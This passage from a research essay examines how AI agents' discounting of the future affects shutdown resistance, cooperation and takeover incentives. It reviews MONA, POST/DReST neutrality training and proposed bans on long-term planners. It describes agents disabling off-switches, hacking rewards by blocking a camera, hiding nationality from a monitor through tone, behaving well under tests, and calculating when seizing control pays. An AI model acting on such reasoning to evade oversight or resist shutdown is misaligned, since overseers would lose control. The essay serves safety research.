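| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 8% |
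| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 0% |

Seven of the eight models cooperated more at γ = 0.99 than at 0.1. Those that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the last four in the table) changed most consistently. The DeepSeek reasoner, when told that γ was 0.1, explained that an immediate saving of 1 was worth more than the expected damage to its reputation, but it reached the opposite conclusion at γ = 0.99.

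Without the public messages, six models never cooperated even when they were patient (γ = 0.99), because nobody else would learn how they had behaved. A known end date also undermines cooperation in theory. Players have no future to protect in the last round, so they defect, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. When Zhu and colleagues announced the last round but kept the messages, five models never cooperated and o4-mini did so only 2% of the time. GPT-4o Mini, however, still cooperated in 96% of rounds.

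Some of the differences are uncertain, because Zhu and colleagues ran each condition only five times and the results varied widely for several models. The experiment also shows how models respond to a discount factor they are given, not how much they value the future by default. Still, it supports the claim that the same patience can lead to opposite behaviour, depending on whether other agents can observe and punish a defection.

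### When the agent can end the game

The agents in the donation game had no way to escape later punishment. An agent that permanently took control would no longer depend on other people's cooperation, so they couldn't punish it by withdrawing it. This is the main reply to the argument from repeated games, and we can test it by adding an option to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent can spend one round, earning nothing, on an attempt to seize control. If it succeeds, it gets 5 in every later round. If it fails, it gets nothing ever again. With a chance of success q, the attempt beats lasting cooperation if

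$$\frac{5q\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{3}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{so}\quad q > \frac{0.6}{\gamma}$$

If an attempt to seize control has an 80% chance of success, an agent with γ below 0.5 defects in the ordinary way because it cares too little about future punishment. It cooperates when γ is between 0.5 and 0.75, and tries to seize control when γ is above 0.75. A more patient agent gives more weight to long-run utility, which favours cooperation at moderate values of γ and seizing control at high ones.

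The reply therefore succeeds when an agent has a good chance of gaining lasting control and would be better off with it. In this example, it fails if the chance of success is below 60%, since then no amount of patience makes the attempt worthwhile. It also fails if control would bring the agent less than 3 per round, perhaps because people contribute something it couldn't get by force. An agent that gained only part of the control it wanted would still have to deal with others who could punish it. This fits Tarsney's distinction between agents within reach of near-absolute power and agents in a world with many centres of power.

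The prospect of the agent taking control can also affect behaviour beforehand. If both sides know when this will happen, and nothing they do beforehand will change it, that date works like a known last round, and cooperation can break down from the first round. If the date is uncertain, cooperation can survive. When each round has a probability p of being the last, the players can still sustain cooperation if γ(1−p) is at least 0.5. At γ = 0.99, p could be as high as 49%. An agent might then cooperate for years, like the one in Saklakov's model that waits for better odds.

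## Making agents care less about the future, and the cost in usefulness

With a 1% daily risk of shutdown, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 disables its off-switch, while an agent with γ = 0.9 leaves it alone. Some researchers therefore want to limit how much an agent cares about the future. Designers could try a lower discount factor, a fixed date after which nothing counts, or training that scores each action as soon as the agent takes it. The drawback is that most useful work involves giving something up now for a benefit later.

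### What a patient agent will pay

Thornley makes this trade-off precise in what he calls his Third Theorem. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent adds up utility over time. It needs only four conditions on the agent's preferences:

- *Option Set Independence*: how the agent ranks two options doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
- *Pareto Indifference*: the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utility at every step and the shutdown button is pressed at the same time in both.
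- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent expects to find five facts today and five tomorrow. Thornley defines the agent as patient in this situation if it would rather find three today and nine tomorrow, and would refuse to switch to seven today and one tomorrow, with all later days the same in each case.

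The proof compares ⟨5, 5, …⟩ with ⟨5, shutdown⟩, in which someone presses the button tomorrow. Completeness implies that the agent prefers to carry on, prefers to shut down, or is indifferent. If it prefers to carry on, Transitivity implies that it also prefers ⟨3, 9, …⟩ to ⟨5, shutdown⟩, so it would give up two facts today to prevent the shutdown. If it prefers to shut down, it also prefers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ to ⟨7, 1, …⟩, so it would give up two facts today to cause the shutdown. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

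A more patient agent will give up more now for the same later gain. An agent that maximises a discounted sum with discount factor γ would sacrifice up to 4γ facts today to find four more tomorrow, which is two facts at γ = 0.5 and 3.6 at γ = 0.9.

In Thornley's example, the agent doesn't care whether it has an idle day before it shuts down. He argues that it should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today if it is to meet even a low standard of usefulness. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩, which it considers as good as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So it would give up 50 facts today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. An agent that maximises a discounted sum would make the same trade at any γ above 50/101, so an effective horizon of two days is enough.

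The theorem describes what an agent would give up if it had the chance, but not whether it will have the chance. In the example, the agent makes the sacrifice for the 101 facts, not for the extra day itself, since an idle day is worth nothing to it. Thornley infers that such an agent would often spend time, energy and computing power on preventing shutdown. That is plausible, but only where using those resources would get the agent a better future.

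The theorem does not apply to an agent that violates one of its conditions. For example, an agent with preferences only between trajectories of equal length violates Completeness. The other option is to make the agent less patient.

### Discounting and end dates

Thornley considers impatient agents a promising idea, but warns that every degree of impatience makes an agent either less useful or less safe to shut down. An agent with no patience at all would give up nothing to keep its shutdown button from being pressed. But it would care only about the result of its next action, and Thornley expects it would seem to be "flailing wildly". With any more patience, the agent is safe only if manipulating the button always means giving up more than the agent is willing to.

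The table shows how usefulness and safety change with γ for an agent that finds five facts a day and could rebuild its instrument to find six.

| γ per day | Longest rebuild the agent accepts | Largest one-time loss it accepts to avert a shutdown tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1 day's output |
| 0.8 | None | 4 days' output |
| 0.9 | 1 day | 9 days' output |
| 0.99 | 18 days | 99 days' output |
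| 0.999 | 182 days | 999 days' output |

At γ = 0.8, the agent won't spend one day on a rebuild that would raise its output by a fifth for ever, yet it would give up four days' output to avoid shutdown. As γ falls, the agent stops making useful investments well before it stops resisting shutdown, because it would lose all its later output in a shutdown, while the rebuild adds only a fifth. The loss it would accept to avoid shutdown (the last column) falls below half a day's output only when γ is below 1/3.

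Impatience is better at preventing an agent from resisting shutdown when shutdown is only a possibility. At a 1% daily risk of shutdown, the agent with γ = 0.9 will rebuild its instrument and still leave the off-switch alone. But if it learns that its operators plan to switch it off tonight, it will give up as much as nine days' output to stop them, so they would be safer if they gave it no warning.

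A fixed end date has a similar weakness. At six facts a day, the agent with a thirty-day assignment would lose 174 facts by shutting down on the first evening. Its reason to resist shutdown is strongest then, when the laboratory knows least about how it behaves. An agent that always counts only the next seven days would lose 36 facts by shutting down on any evening, so its reason to resist stays the same. Both agents neglect projects that produce results too late to count. They also have no reason to avoid causing damage that occurs after the period they care about, unless their utility function penalises the action that causes it.

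### Short-term training and short-term aims

Thornley suggests that developers could produce impatient agents by rewarding them more for facts they discover early. But this assumes that an agent will come to value what its training rewarded. The blog post *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training may not produce myopic cognition.

In the post's example, an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing gives the agent 1 unit of reward in the present episode (one complete run of its task) but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press every time. In the post, leaving the button alone is a simple model of deception, because a deceptive agent gives up reward now to gain more later, for example by hiding its aims during training.

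However, an agent that cares only about the present episode might still leave the button alone. If it presses in every episode, its reward each time is 1 − 10 = −9, whereas if it never presses, its reward is 0. Suppose we treat the agent in each episode as a separate copy. Each copy is better off by 9 if none of them press than if they all do. The copies can't negotiate, and by the time each one chooses, its predecessor has already acted. But because they all reason alike, a copy might take its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did, and so leave the button alone.

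Whether the agent reasons this way depends on its decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, would press the button. According to the post, such an agent might also rewrite itself to accept such deals, because agents that accept them do better in many situations.

Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect as the deal. Suppose every copy of the agent after the thousandth step loses 10 units by pressing. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of those copies, it expects to lose by pressing. Similarly, an agent that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively in case deception benefits it.

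Knowing that an agent is myopic doesn't guarantee that it is safe, because for any sequence of actions, some myopic utility function fits it. For example, a completely myopic agent could have the goal of not pressing the button. According to the post, such odd goals are unlikely in practice.

These are thought experiments, and current training may discourage some of the reasoning they describe. A commenter on the post argues that common forms of reinforcement learning reward agents for breaking deals with their copies, at least if training includes similar situations. The commenter still worries about agents that are uncertain where they are, and expects long-term values to prevail in agents that reflect for long enough. In the comments on *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argues more generally that a system that seems set up to have only short-term desires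 might acquire long-term ones by accident.

### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to limit the horizon of training without losing useful long-term behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains the agent to maximise its score for the present step only, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, adds to that score according to how useful the action seems likely to be later:

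$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. For example, the fact-discovering agent might earn 5 units for using its old instrument today and nothing for rebuilding it. If the overseer expects rebuilding to increase later rewards and adds 20 units of approval, the agent rebuilds even though it gives no weight to future rewards. The agent gains nothing by disabling the off-switch if the overseer gives no approval for it, however much the agent could earn later.

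Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. They prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's present approval, so it might try to make a bad action look good.

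Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether training credited earlier actions with later rewards.

In the first environment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

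In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to her income, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

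In the last environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, reports that MONA could also remove the hack from an agent that had already learned it.

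This is good evidence that MONA removes a reward for multi-step hacks, but weaker evidence about advanced agents. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a toy problem. The follow-up post says that MONA doesn't directly address *goal misgeneralisation*, the failure that led the CoinRun agent to ignore the coin. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with an instilled "character" might pursue hacks that its training doesn't encourage. So MONA doesn't settle whether an agent trained on short-term reward will have short-term aims.

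### What approval costs

By design, an agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training. This is a real loss when the measure is accurate, but may not be when it is flawed, as in the programming task. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance.

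A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer, since it is often easier to recognise a good plan than to produce one. A commenter on *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*, a blog post about the method, observes that an AI overseer could choose the actions itself for a simple task. MONA is more interesting if the agent can suggest better actions than the overseer would find. Even then, MONA loses the plans whose merits the overseer can't see, and those may be among the most valuable.

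Showing the overseer what actually happens after each action might recover this lost performance, but it can also restore the incentive to hack. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the final result and scores every action by it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

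Designers can also let training look several steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when the overseer's judgements were noisy, but made hacking more likely. Very long steps are a problem too, because MONA can't prevent a hack that fits within a single step. For example, the programming model could have written code that stored the expected answer to each test. The researchers advise using steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. In 2025 they presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for the systems of the day, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

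Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested what happens when the overseer is a trained, imperfect model. In the original experiments in this environment, approval came from a perfect judge of the intended behaviour, sometimes with noise added. Heath replaced this judge with simple classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to a hack. The table compares his best result with the data the original team released.

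| Training method | Runs with reward hacking | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a trained overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

With the trained overseer, the agent neither hacked nor did the task in about 88% of runs. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. He also trained his agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. The result does suggest that how much usefulness an agent loses under MONA will depend largely on the quality of the overseer.

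### A ban on capable long-term planners

Training methods limit an agent's horizon only if developers choose to use them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024) proposes laws that would forbid developers from building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The proposed measures include mandatory reporting and controls on production.

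Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with reinforcement learning agents that plan over a long horizon far more effectively than humans. They argue that if such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people sometimes withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop, given the opportunity. They extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, which may have reason to deceive people or escape human control whatever their goals are.

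Cohen and colleagues doubt that a regulator could test each system and ban only those that fail, because they think tests are unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes the dilemma. To find out whether a system would escape human control, testers may have to give it a real opportunity to do so. If the opportunity is fake, the system may notice and behave well.

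The dilemma is worst for far-sighted agents. Suppose a test offers the fact-discovering agent 100 extra facts today for breaking a rule, and the laboratory shuts down any agent that accepts. At six facts a day, an agent with γ = 0.9 values the future it would lose at 54 facts, while an agent with γ = 0.99 values it at 594. The agent with γ = 0.9 therefore breaks the rule even if it knows that it is being tested. The agent with γ = 0.99 refuses if it thinks the chance of a test is more than about 17%, and waits for an opportunity that looks real. A pass is therefore least informative about the agents that regulators most need to identify.

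Still, tests can reveal more than the agent intends if the testers have information that it lacks. In the MONA programming task, an evaluator who looked only at measured reward would have chosen the worse model, but the separate set of tests showed that it was worse. It is an open question whether such methods would work on an agent that plans better than its testers, and Cohen and colleagues' proposal is a reasonable precaution only if they probably would not.

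*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing arguments about shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of existential catastrophe. It adds that the technical remedies carry a high "safety tax" in reduced performance, and that we need to know how strongly agents would resist shutdown to decide whether that loss is justified. Banning long-term planners would sacrifice much more, since society would lose everything that capable ones could safely have done.

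The proposal also needs a test for which systems it covers. A regulator can't simply read the horizon from the training code. The program that Heath used for his MONA agents sets γ to 1, which normally means no discounting, but it divides each run into short pieces so that the agent learns from only one or a few steps at a time. Measuring the system's task horizon wouldn't be enough either, because that reflects its ability and not its aims. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents on the basis of the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these more easily than an agent's aims, but such a rule would also restrict harmless agents that work alone for long periods, and could miss a far-sighted agent that was still waiting for an opportunity to act.

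## Changing what the agent maximises while keeping its foresight

Lowering an agent's discount factor γ makes it give up useful investments well before it stops caring about shutdown. Two other proposals keep the agent's foresight. One stops the agent from comparing futures in which it runs for different lengths of time. The other has it aim for a fixed total utility instead of the highest it can get.

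### Comparing only lives of equal length

Thornley's Third Theorem covers only agents that satisfy Completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to violate this condition in a particular way. He calls the result *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories in which it runs for the same number of steps before shutdown.
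- It has no preference between any two trajectories in which it runs for different numbers of steps.

"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

For example, the fact-discovering agent might prefer ⟨5, 6, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩ but have no preference between either of these and ⟨5, shutdown⟩. No sum of utilities can reproduce this pattern, with or without discounting. A sum gives each trajectory one number, and the number for ⟨5, shutdown⟩ would have to equal the numbers for both longer trajectories, which differ from each other.

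Thornley points out that people have preferences like this too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. But a large enough change to the mint would give that person a preference between mint and pistachio, whereas no change, however large, would give an agent that satisfies POST a preference between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it would have no preference between ⟨5, shutdown⟩ and ⟨5, 1000, shutdown⟩.

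Among trajectories of equal length, the agent can still rank by summed utility, with γ as close to 1 as its designers like.

### From random choice to ignoring the odds

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long lives need not resist shutdown half the time, because real actions rarely fix how long an agent will run. The agent might have a 1% chance of being shut down tonight if it resists and a 99% chance if it doesn't, but either way it could shut down tonight or later. He argues that a competent agent never gives any lifetime a probability of zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

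To predict what the agent does in such cases, Thornley adds a principle called *neutrality*. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours. You wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between lifetimes won't give up anything to make one more likely than another. More exactly, if two options leave the same lifetimes possible, and one is at least as good for every lifetime and better for some, the agent chooses that one, whatever the probabilities of those lifetimes.

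In an example adapted from Thornley, the laboratory will probably shut the agent down tonight and will certainly do so tomorrow night. The agent can find six facts today, or find four and use the remaining time to jam the off-switch. If it is still running tomorrow, it finds six more.

| | Leave the switch alone | Jam the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown tonight | 90% | 10% |
| Total facts if shutdown comes tonight | 6 | 4 |
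| Total facts if shutdown comes tomorrow night | 12 | 10 |
| Expected total facts | 6.6 | 9.4 |

An agent that maximises the expected total jams the switch. With discounting, it does so at any γ above about 0.42. A neutral agent leaves the switch alone, because jamming leaves it with two fewer facts whichever night the shutdown comes.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad compares this reasoning with a bad argument for tax evasion. Whether or not you are going to jail, you would rather have kept your money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying keeps you out of jail. Thornley replies that such cases depend on a preference for the outcome that the payment makes more likely. You would rather pay and stay free than keep your money and go to jail, but the neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. The agent is therefore not making a mistake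 by its own standards, though the people who wanted the extra facts still don't get them.

### How a neutral agent can still invest

Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which one option is better for short lives and the other for long ones, such as whether to rebuild an instrument. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, which he calls *Neutrality+*. He assumes that the agent's preferences within each lifetime satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that its preferences overall are transitive and satisfy a weak form of one of those axioms, independence. The agent then scores an option X by

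$$\sum_{l} u_l(X_l) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{l}\Pr(l\mid X)\,u_l(X_l)$$

where Xₗ is what the option brings if the agent runs for l steps, and uₗ is the utility function for lives of that length. The probabilities of the lifetimes have dropped out. The agent may know perfectly well that jamming the switch would help it run for longer, but this knowledge doesn't affect its score.

Designers can make some lifetimes count for more than others by scaling the functions uₗ. Suppose they give a life of l days the weight p(1−p)ˡ⁻¹, which is the chance of lasting exactly that long if the daily risk of shutdown is p. The facts found on day t then count in every life of at least t days, and the weights of those lives add up to (1−p)ᵗ⁻¹. If xₜ is the number of facts the agent expects to find on day t if it is still running, the score becomes

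$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{t-1}x_t$$

This is the ordinary discounted sum with γ = 1−p, provided that learning how long the agent will run wouldn't change its estimate of xₜ. The discount factor therefore works like a survival probability that the agent can't influence, even by tampering with its off-switch. With p = 1%, the agent will spend eighteen days rebuilding its instrument, just as an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99 does. But it will give up nothing to avert a shutdown tonight, whereas the ordinary agent would give up 99 days' output.

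Because the weights are fixed, the agent also ignores news that should change its plans. If the laboratory announces on Thursday that it will almost certainly shut the agent down on Friday, the agent may still begin an eighteen-day rebuild.

### Training for neutrality

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to train such agents. An agent moves around a small grid and collects coins worth 1, 2 or 3. A run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to eight. The agent can reach the most valuable coin only by extending the run, so ordinary training teaches it to press the button.

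The researchers instead grouped runs into series of 64 and reduced the reward for lengths the agent had already chosen often. In run i of a series, a coin of value c earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ was 0.9. After two long runs, the multiplier for the third run is 0.9 if it is long and about 1.11 if it is short. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember its earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in the time available. They call the scheme *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST.

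They measured *neutrality* as the randomness of the agent's choice between lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same one to 1 if it chose each half the time. *Usefulness* was the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. They trained ten agents with each reward scheme, for 131,072 runs per agent.

| Reward scheme | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
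| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

Dividing by m requires the designers to know the most an agent could achieve, which is unrealistic for complex tasks. In another experiment without this division, one length led to a coin worth 1 and the other to a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A neutrality of 0.5 means choosing one of the lengths about 89% of the time, so a rough estimate of m would be enough to keep the agent from choosing one length with near certainty.

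The usefulness score understates the loss from neutrality because it does not count what the agent gives up by choosing a short run. An agent that collects the 2-coin in half its runs and the 3-coin in the other half averages 2.5, while one that always presses the button averages 3. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that the loss has no upper limit, because the agent would choose at random even if the long run offered a vastly more valuable coin.

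When the length of a run is uncertain, a neutral agent no longer has to make such wasteful choices, but it still won't give up anything to get more time. For example, the fact-discovering agent wouldn't spend a few minutes of its own accord on a form to renew its assignment, even if the renewal would let it discover a thousand more facts. The laboratory would have to handle renewals itself or reward the agent separately for filling in the form.

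### Tests on neural networks and language models

The agents in the first experiments learned a separate table of choices for each grid, so the results couldn't show whether neutrality would carry over to new situations. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. With two standard training algorithms, DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and about 0.75 for usefulness. They were 11% and 18% more useful than agents with ordinary rewards. The researchers suspect that random choice kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

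An expanded version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests the theory more directly. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short and a long run. After fine-tuning, both models chose almost equally between the two good options on new kinds of task. Before fine-tuning, Qwen had chosen the long runs with a probability of 99.5%.

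The models then faced 500 prompts of a different type, in which they could choose to make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raised the expected score but lowered the score at every possible length, as jamming the switch does in the table above.

| Model | Average probability of paying | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
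| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

None of the training prompts involved uncertain lengths, so this is evidence that training on POST moves models towards neutrality. But a neutral agent would never accept a loss to influence shutdown, and the trained models still chose to do so with a probability of 23% to 30%. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for every length, so it may have learned a cruder rule, such as "never influence shutdown". These small models were also picking options in short written scenarios, which is very different from having a goal that shutdown would frustrate.

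### What a neutral agent may still do

A neutral agent still has reason to remove obstacles other than shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, so a rubbish-collecting robot will wait for a gap in the traffic instead of walking in front of cars, because being hit would reduce its utility without changing when the signal arrives. For the same reason, the agent will resist people who try to stop it in any other way. With weights that match a daily risk of 1%, an agent that finds six facts a day would give up as many as 594 facts to prevent someone from cutting its power without sending the signal, so its operators need to make sure that the signal always gets through. An agent might also block the signal by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the button, so Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

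Within each lifetime, the agent also has the usual reasons to gather resources, and it may gather them more recklessly. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that wants to increase its user's bank balance can earn $1 legally or steal $2. If it earns the money legally, it has a 99% chance of still running at the next step, when it will earn another $100. If it steals, the chance is only 1%. Earning legally has an expected value of $100 and stealing $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing yields more both if the agent is shut down before the next step ($2 rather than $1) and if it keeps running ($102 rather than $101).

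Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a good answer when the damage is small and people notice it in time, but it is weaker for an agent that could do lasting harm before anyone sends the shutdown signal. The threat of shutdown would deter an ordinary far-sighted agent from seizing the farms in the earlier example, but a neutral agent ignores that threat. It won't spend resources on hiding the seizure to avoid shutdown, though it might do so to stop people from taking the land back.

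Neutral agents can even have a reason to arrange resistance in advance. In another example, a coin toss determines what an agent can earn on its third day. If the coin lands one way, the agent will certainly run for the third day but earn nothing. If it lands the other way, the agent will probably shut down before the third day, but will earn $3 if it doesn't. The agent can build a robot that will prevent the shutdown in the second case. This makes a larger share of its three-day lives profitable, and raises its expected total in a three-day life from $2.50 to about $3.33. Thornley calls this *managing the news*, and argues that the cost of building the robot will usually deter the agent. If the two possible lifetimes count equally, the agent builds the robot only if the robot costs less than about 42 cents, because the agent counts the cost once for each lifetime.

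### Whether the preference would last

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to bad trades. Suppose it has ⟨5, 6, shutdown⟩ and someone offers ⟨5, shutdown⟩ in exchange. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. If it then accepts ⟨5, 5, shutdown⟩ for the same reason, it ends up worse off than it started. Critics infer that a capable agent would protect itself by completing its preferences, and would then care about shutdown again.

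Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by deciding in advance never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up, and sticking to that plan. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect present choices in this way, but Thornley points out that designers only need the agent to do it, whether or not it is rational. His reply shows that an agent could keep incomplete preferences without losing out, but not that training would produce such an agent.

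The agent might also build other agents that aren't neutral. According to a reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, POST alone doesn't rule this out, but exact copies would be neutral too, and people could notice the training needed to produce a capable agent with different preferences. The agent would also have no reason to spend extra resources on secrecy to avoid shutdown. These arguments depend on people watching closely enough, and on the agent having no easy access to other systems that already aren't neutral.

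Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than human values, because it is simple and trainers can observe how long each run lasts. The language-model results give this some support, but the researchers have not yet compared how well POST and other trained preferences carry over to new situations.

### Aiming for a total instead of the maximum

An agent that satisfies POST still maximises within each lifetime, whereas an *aspiration-based* agent does not maximise. Its designers give it a target, and it may follow any policy whose expected total equals that target. It has to look as far ahead as a maximiser does, because it needs to know what total each policy would bring.

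Suppose the fact-discovering agent has γ = 0.99, finds six facts a day, and faces a 1% daily risk of shutdown. If it works normally and leaves the off-switch alone, its expected discounted total is about 302. If it spends a day disabling the switch, the total rises to 594. A maximiser disables the switch, but an agent with a target of 300 can meet that target by working almost normally. If no single policy matches the target, the agent can choose at random between a policy whose expected total is too low and one whose total is too high. For example, if the two totals are 200 and 600, it can average 300 by choosing the second policy with probability 1/4.

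A modest target therefore removes the agent's need for extreme measures and most of its reason to acquire more resources, but it doesn't rule those measures out. The agent can also reach an expected total of 300 by disabling the switch and then resting for about half the time. Designers need a further rule for choosing among the policies that meet the target, such as preferring those that change the world least.

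They also have to set the target at a suitable level. If it is too low, the agent leaves useful work undone. If the target is 500, finding six facts a day will be enough only if the daily risk of shutdown falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The agent must therefore either reduce that risk or find more facts each day.

A more basic difficulty arises if the agent has to make sure of reaching its target. Suppose it needs to find 300 facts in all, without discounting, and prefers whichever policy makes this most likely. It then maximises a probability instead of its total. At six facts a day it needs fifty days, and it has only a 61% chance of lasting that long. Disabling the switch takes one day and raises the chance to 100%, if nothing else can go wrong. If other things can go wrong, the agent has reason to add guards, spare computers and repeated checks that it has counted correctly, because each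 makes success a little more likely.

An agent that only needs its expected total to be right avoids this problem, but it will accept extreme gambles. It would value an even chance of 600 or nothing the same as a certain 300. Designers could require the total to vary less, but then removing the risk of shutdown would again help the agent meet its goal. An agent that accepts any total above 300 would be dangerous for a different reason, because it could meet that condition by building a maximiser to do the work.

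Designers could combine a target with POST by asking for three facts per day of operation, however long the agent runs. The agent would then have no reason to hasten or delay its shutdown, and could meet its target at half its usual output. But if it had to be certain of meeting the target within each lifetime, it would still have reason to guard its power supply, because a power cut without the shutdown signal could make it miss the target.

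## Whether trained AI systems have goals of this kind

Neutrality and fixed targets are remedies for agents that would otherwise maximise summed utility over a long future. Developers train a large language model to predict text and then reward it for good answers and finished tasks. Any goals it has come from this training, since nobody programs in a sum to maximise. Some researchers argue that capable systems will come to resemble utility maximisers anyway. Others reply that an agent can be fully coherent without caring about the long run at all.

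### What coherence requires

The argument for convergence on utility maximisation starts with the losses that cyclic preferences can cause. Suppose the fact-discovering agent prefers archive A to archive B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up one unit of computing time to switch to an archive it prefers. If it starts with A, it will swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, ending with the same archive and three fewer units. Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008 that self-improving systems would remove such cycles and come to maximise expected utility.

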